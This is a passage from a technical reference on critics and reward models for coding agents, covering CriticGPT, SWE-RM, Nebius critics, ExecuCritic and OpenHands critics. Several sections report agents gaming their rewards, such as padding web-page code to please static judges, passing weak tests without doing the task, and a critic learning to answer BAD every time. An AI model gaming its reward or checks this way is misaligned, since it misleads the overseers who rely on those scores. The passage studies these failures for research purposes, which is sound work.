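To test naturally occurring errors, OpenAI used code that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself and that an earlier contractor had marked down for a clear fault. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. The paper gives a 69% interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, and the usual 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%. Raters also preferred CriticGPT to ordinary ChatGPT 63% of the time, which suggests that ChatGPT was already about as good as the contractors on these errors.

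The lower figure, for natural errors, is a better guide to ordinary use because CriticGPT had trained on bugs much like the inserted ones. But a person had already noticed each of the natural errors, so they were probably easier to find than average. Results on them can't show whether CriticGPT finds errors that people overlook.

In a further experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of them were not code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor looked at the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's help, since the 24%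 covers only answers where it had reported a problem. Still, the critic led people to hundreds of errors that a paid reviewer had missed, along with about three less useful reports for each one.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know some of the libraries. Some of the bugs were also hard. The researchers expect some people could beat the model. The maintainers in METR's study, who knew their projects well, would have been harder for it to beat.

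### What people add to the critic

OpenAI also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. The contractors received a form prefilled with its critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added new ones.

Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer false ones. Contractors working alone had the lowest rates of invented problems and nitpicks, followed by contractors using CriticGPT, CriticGPT by itself, and ordinary ChatGPT. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart without exact numbers, and describes the rate for its own method as "still quite high".

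The human reviewers therefore mainly removed false complaints. Lowering the search weight would also reduce false complaints, but the critique would then miss more real problems. For a given level of thoroughness, the teams of reviewers and CriticGPT made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any setting OpenAI tried.

However, the benefit did not show up in the overall ratings. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time, but did not mention that the critic did about as well without the people. The result fits a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people and AI together did worse,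 on average, than the better of the two alone.

Critics can also mislead people. OpenAI says that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic had invented. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with inserted faults. The developers reviewed some programs alone and others with a review by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised and tended to look only at the code it had flagged. With its review, they found more minor issues than they did alone, but the number of serious issues they found did not increase. They also didn't save any time, even when the researchers gave them a review that correctly listed every inserted fault, because they still had to check each comment.

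GPT-4 had no special training as a critic in that study, and most of the faults concerned maintainability, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's. But a team that gets most of its bug reports from the critic and looks nowhere else will overlook any bugs the critic misses.

The way a critic presents its findings may affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. For code, the equivalent evidence might be an input that makes the program fail, which the reviewer can run. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence also gave better results than either alone, though having a person edit the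 AI's work may not.

OpenAI's most direct test of whether critiques help people make the right decision found no significant benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques came from an early critic without the search, and OpenAI had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique of each. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic needed more computing power to match the effort spent on sampling solutions. The same imbalance could arise in best-of-K selection if an agent makes many attempts and the critic reviews each only once.

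OpenAI also did not test whether ChatGPT writes better code after training on ratings made with the critic's help. It assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, which seems reasonable. But if the critic repeatedly makes the same mistake and contractors accept it, ChatGPT will learn the mistake.

### From short answers to whole repositories

CriticGPT read one short answer at a time. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% were no longer than 660. The critic could not open other files, and the experiment did not cover complex bugs spread over many lines. A coding agent's patch often depends on code elsewhere in the project, so good results on short answers are weak evidence of how well a critic would review such a patch.

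Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested current review agents on whole repositories. They created 1,000 review tasks by tracing bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them. An agent reviewed each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and three language models decided by majority vote whether any of the agent's top five comments described the bug. This method avoids the artificiality of inserted bugs, but linking a bug to the right pull request is error-prone. When the researchers checked 40 tasks by hand, 37 were valid.

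The agent found 47.7% of the bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released about five months later. With Opus 5, it found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. Review agents can therefore find many bugs that got past human review, which OpenAI could not test with its natural errors. But Yang and colleagues measured only how many known bugs the agents found, not how many of their other comments were false. Results were also up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the project beyond the change itself.

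## SWE-RM: a reward model as training signal, alone and with tests

OpenAI assumed that better reviews would lead to better training, but did not check. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, checked this for coding agents. The researchers built a critic that scores whole trajectories, then trained agents on its scores alone, on test results alone, and on both together. This is the most direct test in this reference of a critic as the only judge in training.

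### From a trajectory to a score

SWE-RM starts from a Qwen language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at any moment. It reads the full record of an agent's work, including the output of every command, followed by the final patch. It must answer YES or NO to a prompt about whether the agent resolved the user's request.

A bare YES would hide how close the decision was, so the score uses the probabilities behind the answer. If l_yes and l_no are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two words, the score is

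*s* = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)).

The exponentials undo the logarithms, so *s* is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

For training data, Shum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and two of Qwen's coding models attempt tasks from four public collections. They gathered more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000, from roughly 170 projects. Training raised the probability of the word YES for each trajectory whose patch passed the tests that the original fix had made pass, and of NO for the rest.

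The critic therefore learns to predict test results without running the tests, and it inherits the tests' faults. As in SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests cause some correct patches to be labelled NO, and weak tests cause some wrong ones to be labelled YES. Shum and colleagues dropped every task that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This filter also removes some tasks that are merely hard, and it keeps tasks with weak tests, since plenty of attempts pass them. The researchers believe that with enough varied data the critic learns a cleaner signal than its labels, which is plausible for random errors. But tests almost never fail a patch for duplicated logic or needless complexity, so the labels do little to teach the critic to score such patches lower.

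### Choosing among 32 attempts

Shum and colleagues first used SWE-RM for best-of-K selection on SWE-bench Verified, with 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks. They compared it with selectors from three earlier projects: Agentless, which writes its own tests and uses the results to pick a patch; SWE-Gym, which uses a critic; and DeepSWE, which has one test-based selector and one critic.

| Share of tasks solved | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
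|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym critic | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE critic | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Half of the older selectors' results are below the score for a single attempt, so choosing among 32 attempts with a poor selector can be worse than making only one. SWE-RM's gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points are large, but they do not show that a critic beats good tests, because the test-based selectors ran model-written tests rather than the benchmark's hidden ones.

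Much of SWE-RM's advantage seems to come from reading whole trajectories. A version limited to 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym critic, could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and its choices solved 67.4% of the tasks. A version with a 256,000-token limit could score all of them, and its choices solved 74.4%.

The amount of training data also mattered. Critics trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples could do worse as the number of attempts grew. Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to get a mistakenly high score, and one such score is enough to lose the task.

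### Two critics that choose equally well

The main finding comes from two smaller critics that Shum and colleagues built early in the project. Both improved selection by almost the same amount, so they would have seemed interchangeable if tested only on selection. They then used each critic to train an agent.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
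| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Source of the examples | several agents and task collections | one outside agent, one collection |
| Agent trained on its scores | improved steadily | became unstable, then collapsed |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the scores into ten bands. For each band, they measured the gap between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more scores. Critic B's error is almost three times critic A's.

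Selection depends only on which attempt gets the top score, while training uses every score. The training algorithm samples 16 attempts at a task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. Training then makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

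Suppose an agent makes four attempts, of which the first two are correct. One critic scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Both critics would select the first attempt. In training, the first critic gives both correct attempts a positive advantage. The second critic's scores average 0.6, so the second attempt, at 0.3, gets an advantage of −1.41, and training discourages this correct solution as strongly as it encourages the first.

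Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to both the lower AUC and the worse calibration. The example illustrates the effect of AUC. For calibration, they argue in their appendix that a well-calibrated score produces, on average, the same update as the true labels would. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. If 60% of attempts are correct, a critic that scores every attempt 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from it because every attempt gets the same score.

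Some miscalibration is also harmless when the critic's score is the whole reward. For example, halving every score has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The collapse is therefore more likely to come from the critic ranking attempts at the same task in the wrong order, though uneven miscalibration could contribute.

Another experiment in the paper suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed but changed the mix from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the critic's calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.541, while its AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738 and best-of-32 selection from 71.0% to 70.6%. If an agent trained well with scores from the critic that saw mostly failures as its reward, calibration would matter less than the paper suggests.

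The comparison covers only one pair of critics, A and B, which also differ in whose work they learned from. Still, it is enough to show that a critic can select well without being a good reward.

### The combined reward

For the full experiment, Shum and colleagues added the critic's score *s* to a number that depends on how the attempt ended:

- 1 + *s* if the patch passes the tests
- 0 + *s* if the agent finishes but the patch fails
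- −0.5 + *s* if the agent does not finish

Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, a successful attempt gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails gets one between 0 and 1. The critic can rank attempts within each group, but it cannot rank a failure above a success. This table shows an example with four attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Tests | *s* | Combined reward | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, combined |
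|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.00 | +1.22 |
| 2 | pass | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.00 | +0.64 |
| 3 | fail | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.36 |

With tests alone, the agent learns the same amount from both successes. With the combined reward, it learns more from the first, and it moves away from the fourth attempt faster than from the third, which may have been nearly right. An unfinished attempt can also earn more than a finished failure. One with a score of 0.7 earns 0.2, which is more than the fourth attempt earned.

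This arrangement limits the damage from a bad critic but not from bad tests. Whatever the critic's score, a faulty patch that passes a weak test earns at least 1, and a correct patch that an overly strict test rejects earns at most 1. An agent that passes the tests without doing the task would still get the higher reward.

The barrier between success and failure also has no effect when all the attempts at a task fail. Tests alone then give every attempt the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group, while with the combined reward it learns only from the critic. If four failed attempts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets an advantage of +1.63, which is higher than any success in the table. Tiny differences in score can still produce large advantages: scores of 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08 lead to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The same is true when every attempt passes, because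 the critic is again the only source of differences in reward.

This can be useful if the tests were too strict or the task was slightly too hard, because the critic's scores may steer the agent toward the most promising failed attempt. But even with the combined reward, the critic is the sole judge on some tasks. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too difficult, which should make such cases less common.

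### Four ways to train the same agent

The researchers trained four copies of an agent for about 100 steps, each with a different reward: SWE-RM combined with the tests, the tests alone, SWE-RM alone, and a poorly calibrated critic. The poorly calibrated critic was trained on only 5,000 examples and is a different model from critic B. According to the paper, it was comparable to SWE-RM at selection. Each trained agent then attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified once.

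The agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks, and the one trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. The agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved faster at first, because SWE-RM's scores distinguish between attempts with the same test results, but it finished weaker. Shum and colleagues think errors in those scores held it back.

The researchers also tested the agents on four other benchmarks. Three have repository tasks like those in SWE-bench, and the fourth, Terminal Bench, has command-line tasks.

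| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward's three-point lead over tests alone on Verified amounts to 15 tasks, which could easily be luck. It also leads by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four other benchmarks, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gains. Luck in the training run is harder to rule out, because all five results come from the same trained agent.

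SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on the four other benchmarks. So a good critic can replace test results as the reward, at least in a short training run. That could save a lot of computing, since running tests on a repository is slow, and it would allow training on tasks that have no tests.

The result does not show that training can do without tests. SWE-RM was itself trained to recognize success from about 100,000 test results. The agents' training tasks came from two of the collections that had supplied those results, so SWE-RM may already have learned from tested attempts at some of the same tasks. A fairer trial of a critic as sole judge would use projects with no test results in the critic's training data. Tests also produced every score in the table, so the scores would not show whether SWE-RM had taught the agent to write cleaner code, or worse code that still passed.

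The agent that learned from the poorly calibrated critic solved only half to two-thirds as many tasks on the other benchmarks as the agent that learned from tests. When a critic is the only judge, the outcome depends almost entirely on that critic. Best-of-K selection, the usual check, did not identify the bad one in either experiment.

### Why a prompt was not enough

A simpler alternative to training a critic is to ask a capable model whether the patch is good. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a 2025 post from the cloud-computing company Nebius, reports a test of this approach. The researchers gave agent trajectories to an open reasoning model and asked for a verdict of GOOD or BAD. The prompt told the model to be very strict and to answer BAD whenever it had a reason for doubt.

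The model was still too optimistic. Its GOOD verdicts had high recall but poor precision. Nebius explains that trajectories usually look plausible, and that its prompt did not cover all the reasons a plausible patch might fail. A longer prompt might have made the model less optimistic, but the researchers chose to train it instead. Hu and Chong's critic was similarly lenient before training. When selecting among attempts by a stronger agent that used different tools, the prompted critic did no better than chance.

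Nebius then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the test result and 0 otherwise. Most of the training trajectories were failures, and the critic soon answered BAD every time, whatever its reasoning had concluded. Balancing the data fixed this, but the critic was no more precise than the prompted one, so the researchers changed the rewards.

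| What the critic does | Balanced reward | Reward favouring precision | Reward favouring precision more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct patch | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Accepts a faulty patch | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Rejects a correct patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects a faulty patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers determine how sure the critic should be before it accepts a patch. If a patch is correct with probability *p*, then under the last scheme accepting it earns 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and rejecting it earns 1 − *p*, so accepting earns more only when *p* is above 0.8. The threshold is about 0.65 under the middle scheme and 0.5 under the balanced one.

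One of the two precision-weighted critics was best at selecting attempts, and the balanced critic was the worst of those trained this way. The prompted critic selected about as well as the other precision-weighted one. It accepted many bad attempts but recognised some good ones that the stricter critic missed. These comparisons used only 50 tasks with 10 attempts each, so small differences mean little.

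*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a similar failure. In its training data, 85% of the candidates were unacceptable, so a judge rewarded only for its verdict could do well by favouring rejection. The judge's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on new cases stayed between 56% and 58%. The paper's method therefore gives little reward for a correct rejection unless the judge also produces an input that makes the program fail when run.

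Nebius also looked at cases where a precision-weighted critic was confident and wrong. In one, an agent had to make an argument of a Django function optional. It made the change and tested it successfully, but missed a function in another file that passed the argument along and needed the same edit. The agent had never searched for that function, so the trajectory didn't mention it. SWE-RM has the same limitation because it reads only the trajectory and the patch. A critic would have to search the repository or run the code to catch this kind of mistake.

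In another case, a strict critic may have been right to reject a patch that passed the tests. The task was to stop Sphinx from documenting a module's contents when the module's list of public names is empty. A lenient critic accepted the agent's patch. The strict critic rejected it, partly because the agent had put the check in code that handles every kind of object, although only modules normally have such a list. A maintainer might well object to the same thing. But because the labels come from tests, training counts this rejection as an error and so discourages the critic from raising concerns that the tests do not cover.

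### When agents learn to please the critic

A critic is usually most accurate on the kind of work it was trained on. As the agent trains, its attempts resemble that work less, and over-optimisation becomes more likely. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation for text. There is less evidence for code, but several results suggest that it happens there too.

Nebius saw this problem without training the agent on a critic's scores. Its earlier critic predicted how likely an unfinished attempt was to succeed, and the agent used those predictions to choose its next step. The predictions rose over the course of unsuccessful attempts because the search selected steps that the critic overrated. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports a related weakness in critics that learn to score partial trajectories, which can be sensitive to a change of agent or of the software around it.

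The clearest 2026 measurement comes from the Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon*, which compares three judges as rewards for agents that write web pages. The first judge inspects screenshots, and the second inspects screenshots and source code. For the third, a browser clicks, scrolls and fills in forms, and a model scores the recording. Agents trained with either of the first two judges learned to write ever longer code by padding their styling and scripts. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the agents did better on held-out tasks.

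Before training, the static judge's ranking of eight models correlated closely with the human ranking, at 0.81 using one scoring model and 0.91 using another. But the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons between outputs, and the scoring model with the better ranking had the lower agreement. Errors on single outputs can average out over hundreds of tasks when ranking models. In training, the agent learns from single outputs, so the correlation was as poor a guide to the judge's usefulness there as critic B's selection gain had been to critic B's.

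Running the page helped because an agent can't make a button work by lengthening the stylesheet. This check probably won't prevent over-optimisation permanently, since a model still scores the recording. The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, and for that reason it decided against training a reward model on its users' reactions.

SWE-RM's runs lasted about 100 steps, which may have been too short for an agent to discover much. One could find out by training an agent on the critic for much longer and, at intervals, having people judge its code, or at least running tests on it that the critic never learned from.

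### ExecuCritic: training the critic along with the agent

One way to keep a critic from becoming outdated as the agent changes is to continue training it. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) updates a coding model and its critic together. The coding model writes eight solutions to a task, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) tests them. The critic reads each solution, writes a short diagnosis, and predicts whether the solution passes. It then learns from the test results to predict the outcome, score passing solutions above failing ones by a margin, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import.

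The coding model learns from both the tests and the critic, but the critic's influence depends on how well it agrees with the tests on that very task. The advantage of solution *i* is

*A*ᵢ + α*ρS*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the advantage from the tests, *S*ᵢ is the critic's score after the same standardisation, α is fixed at 0.5, and *ρ* is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in the group.

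Suppose four of the eight solutions pass, so each passing solution has a test advantage of +1. If *ρ* is 0.6, a passing solution whose critic score is one standard deviation above average gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.3, and one whose score is one standard deviation below average gets 0.7. If the critic's scores are unrelated to the test results, *ρ* is near zero and both get about 1. With eight solutions and these settings, the critic's term can never raise a failing solution above a passing one.

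ExecuCritic's formula differs from SWE-RM's when all eight solutions fail. SWE-RM's reward then depends entirely on the critic. In ExecuCritic's formula, the correlation is undefined because the eight results are identical, and the natural choice is to treat it as zero, which removes the critic from the calculation. ExecuCritic would then avoid learning from a critic whose scores can't be checked, but it would also learn nothing from the hardest tasks.

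Cao and He tested the method mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using six sets of programming problems and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench.

| Version | Average on six problem sets | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full ExecuCritic | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| One round at the time of use | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the coding model | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Constant trust in the critic (*ρ* = 1) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
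| Critic left out of the reward | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Tests alone, no critic at all | 44.9% | 14.6% |

The gain over tests alone on SWE-bench Lite is 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.5 over three training runs. Most of this gain disappears when the critic is not trained alongside the coding model, or when its weight does not depend on its agreement with the tests. Both of those versions still do slightly better than leaving the critic out of the reward.

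Part of the gain comes from using the critic after training. The critic picks three of eight candidates to run. If all three fail, the coding model gets the critic's diagnosis and tries again, for up to three rounds. Limiting it to one round lowers the score on the problem sets by 1.4 points. Using the critic this way also saves time, since the system needed 10.7 sandbox runs per solved repository task, compared with 18.6 for the model trained on tests alone.

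The critic's accuracy is hard to judge from the preprint's figures. The preprint reports an AUC of 0.728 and a rank correlation of 0.71 for telling passes from failures, but an AUC that low would normally go with a correlation below 0.4, so the two can hardly describe the same comparison. It also reports the same AUC for a different task, deciding which generated tests to trust. These inconsistencies don't affect the solve rates.

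Cao and He report that they saw no reward hacking, and suggest that the link to test results prevented it. But their coding model, which solves 18% of SWE-bench Lite, may have been too weak to find loopholes that a stronger model would find. Their method also needs working tests for every training task, which rules out work such as documentation unless someone builds a substitute for the tests.

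## The OpenHands critic: learning from what users kept

Cao and He's method needs working tests for every training task, and most everyday requests to a coding agent come without any. But a company that runs an agent has a record of what its users did with the code. OpenHands first trained a critic on test results, and a year later trained another partly on how much of the agent's code users had kept.

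### The 2025 critic

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a critic built for best-of-K selection. OpenHands ran its agent on tasks from SWE-Gym, which is separate from SWE-Bench Verified, tested the agent's solutions, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the test results.

The tests give one result per trajectory, but the critic learned to score every step. Training set a target for each step by working backwards from the end:

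*r*ₜ = γ*r*ₜ₊₁,

where the last step's target is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and γ is 0.99. In a successful trajectory, the target is 0.99 one step before the end, about 0.61 fifty steps before it and about 0.37 a hundred steps before it. In a failed trajectory, every target is 0. A low score can therefore mean that the agent is failing, or only that it still has a long way to go. This matters little when the critic compares finished attempts. It matters more if the critic guides an agent in the middle of a task, which Wang hoped to try next.

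With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent's model, OpenHands solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt and 66.4% by choosing among five attempts. Some of that gain came from discarding patches that failed the project's existing tests or a test meant to reproduce the bug, which OpenHands did before using the critic. The post doesn't report how much each step contributed.

Wang preferred a trained critic to a prompted one because he believed that, with enough data, it could generalise to everyday programming. OpenHands later had the data to test that belief.

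### Segments, merges and surviving lines

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 38,241 conversations between users and the OpenHands agent. One conversation can contain several requests, some of which go well and some badly, so the researchers split the conversations into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's message and includes everything the agent does in response until it declares that it has finished.

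Some segments led to code in a pull request, and for these the researchers could find out what happened next. They used two outcome labels. The PR merge label is 1 if the project merged the pull request and 0 if it did not, and every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label. Code survival is the share of a segment's own lines that are still present in the final merged change:

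survival(*s*) = (lines from *s* in the merged change) / (all lines that *s* added or modified).

Both counts run over all the commits, or saved batches of changes, that the segment produced.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a login that accepts an empty password. The agent commits a 30-line repair and 10 lines of extra logging, and says it has finished. The developer replies, "Remove the logging and add a test." The agent deletes the 10 lines and commits a 20-line test, and the project merges the result. The first segment's survival is 30/40, or 0.75, and the second's is 20/20, or 1. The merge label is 1 for both, so it doesn't show that the developer rejected part of the first segment's work.

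Survival labels are rare because the researchers required firm evidence that a segment had produced a commit, such as the commit's identifier in a command's output, and left ambiguous cases unlabelled. Only 5,349 segments (about 4%) have a survival label, and 9,750 (about 6%) have a merge label. The labelled data will often omit work that the user committed by hand, as well as segments in which the agent only answered a question or got stuck before committing anything.

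The label is also less reliable when users don't review the code carefully. If a developer merges everything unread, every line counts as kept. Because the formula weights all lines equally, a long configuration file that nobody looked at can affect the score more than the ten lines that mattered. The calculation matches lines by file and text, so a good function that was moved to another file would be counted as discarded.

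OpenHands measures code survival only up to the merge. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests after the merge, until somebody changed or deleted them or the study ended. About 36% of the commits that modified agent-written code fixed bugs, while 38% made improvements or added features, so a changed line is weak evidence that the original was faulty. The size and recent history of a file also predicted whether its agent-written code would change (AUC 0.78) better than the code itself did (0.70). If the same is true before the merge, a survival label partly reflects which file the agent was working in, and a critic could predict the label fairly well without judging the code.

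### Twenty-four features for the unlabelled segments

Training a critic on survival labels alone would leave about 96% of the data unused, so Wang and colleagues described every segment with 24 features that a reader could identify from the conversation.

Thirteen of the features are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action three or more times, or adding something nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall mood and whether it corrects the agent ("Use DESC not ASC") or asks to undo the work. The other two record infrastructure failures, separating those the agent caused from those it could not have prevented. The researchers made this list by asking language models what distinguished good interactions from bad ones, then having experts merge, split and reword the suggestions.

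OpenAI's o3 model labelled the segments. Its input included the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the project merged the code or how much of it survived. It was instructed to mark a fault only when it could point to specific evidence.

The critic is much smaller, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It reads a segment up to the point where the agent finishes, then estimates the probability of each feature and of success. Some features describe the user's next message, so the critic has to predict them before the user has replied. In training, the critic learns to predict features from every segment, but it learns to predict success only from segments with an outcome label.

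The segments without survival labels help because the same network produces both kinds of prediction. The critic can use 150,000 segments to learn to recognise when an agent has skipped its tests. It then needs the 4,266 training segments with survival labels only to learn how much skipping tests matters. Without the features, it would have to learn both from those 4,266 segments, and could easily learn an accidental pattern instead.

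The critic learns from o3's labels, so it also learns any mistakes in them. Its feature predictions match those labels with an average AUC of 0.78, ranging from 0.94 for repeated failed actions to 0.66 for misused tools (leaving out a rare catch-all category). Wang and colleagues note that these scores measure consistency with o3's labels, which people have not verified. The critic's advantage over o3 is speed, at about one second per segment compared with 17.

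The critic's input was limited to 64,000 tokens in training, and the researchers removed the beginning of longer segments. More than a tenth of the segments exceed that limit, so the critic may have judged some of them without the request in its input.

### What carried over from benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained several critics and scored each on held-out real segments. They also had each critic choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The selection results cover only the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed.

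| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Best-of-8, 148 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and features, success = every line kept | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and features, success = at least half kept | 0.54 | 72.1% |
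| Survival and features, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark tests was no better than chance at predicting what happened to real code. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is different from pleasing users, and that a critic needs real-world data.

But the critic also chose poorly among attempts on SWE-bench, where it did 12.3 points worse than random choice. It was trained on only 4,238 benchmark trajectories, and Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples can get worse as the number of attempts grows. A benchmark critic trained on 100,000 examples might carry over better to real use, but nobody seems to have tried one on OpenHands' data.

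For each feature, the researchers compared the success rates of segments with and without it. This comparison gives better evidence that benchmarks and real use differ, because it does not depend on how well anyone trained a critic.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 points | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
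| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Added unrequested features | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asked to remove or undo work | – | – | −13 |

An unfinished implementation nearly always hurts on a benchmark, where the agent gets no second chance. In real use, the developer can ask for the rest in the next message and keep the lines already written. The surprising +6 for repeated failures may come from how the data was selected, since an agent that got stuck and never recovered would usually leave no commit and so no survival label.

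Segments in which the agent added unrequested features did slightly better on the real-world measure. Users may have liked the extras, or may not have bothered to remove them. Either way, training on this label gives a critic little signal to penalize such additions, even though over-editing is one of the faults that tests miss and that people most need a critic to catch.

### Is survival a better label than merging?

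Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merging as a label, citing AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging. Both figures come from critics that also learned the features. Without the features, the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging. Each critic also predicts its own label, so the AUCs measure performance on different tasks, and one outcome could simply be easier to predict.

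The researchers also argue that survival is the finer measure because it can record partial success. The best critic, however, was trained on a label that was 1 if every line survived and 0 otherwise, so the 0.75 in the login example would count as a failure. The critic trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines had an AUC of 0.51.

The critics differ only in how they treat the same survival data, yet their results range from 0.51 to 0.69, which makes the 0.69 look fragile. The held-back segments come from 386 conversations, and segments from one conversation are likely to resemble each other, so the 1,083 survival labels provide less evidence than 1,083 independent labels would. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much this can matter in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They ran 22 versions of a cross-project comparison between human code and code by Devin,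 an autonomous agent. When they treated every line as independent, 15 versions found that Devin's code was modified sooner, but only 3 did once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

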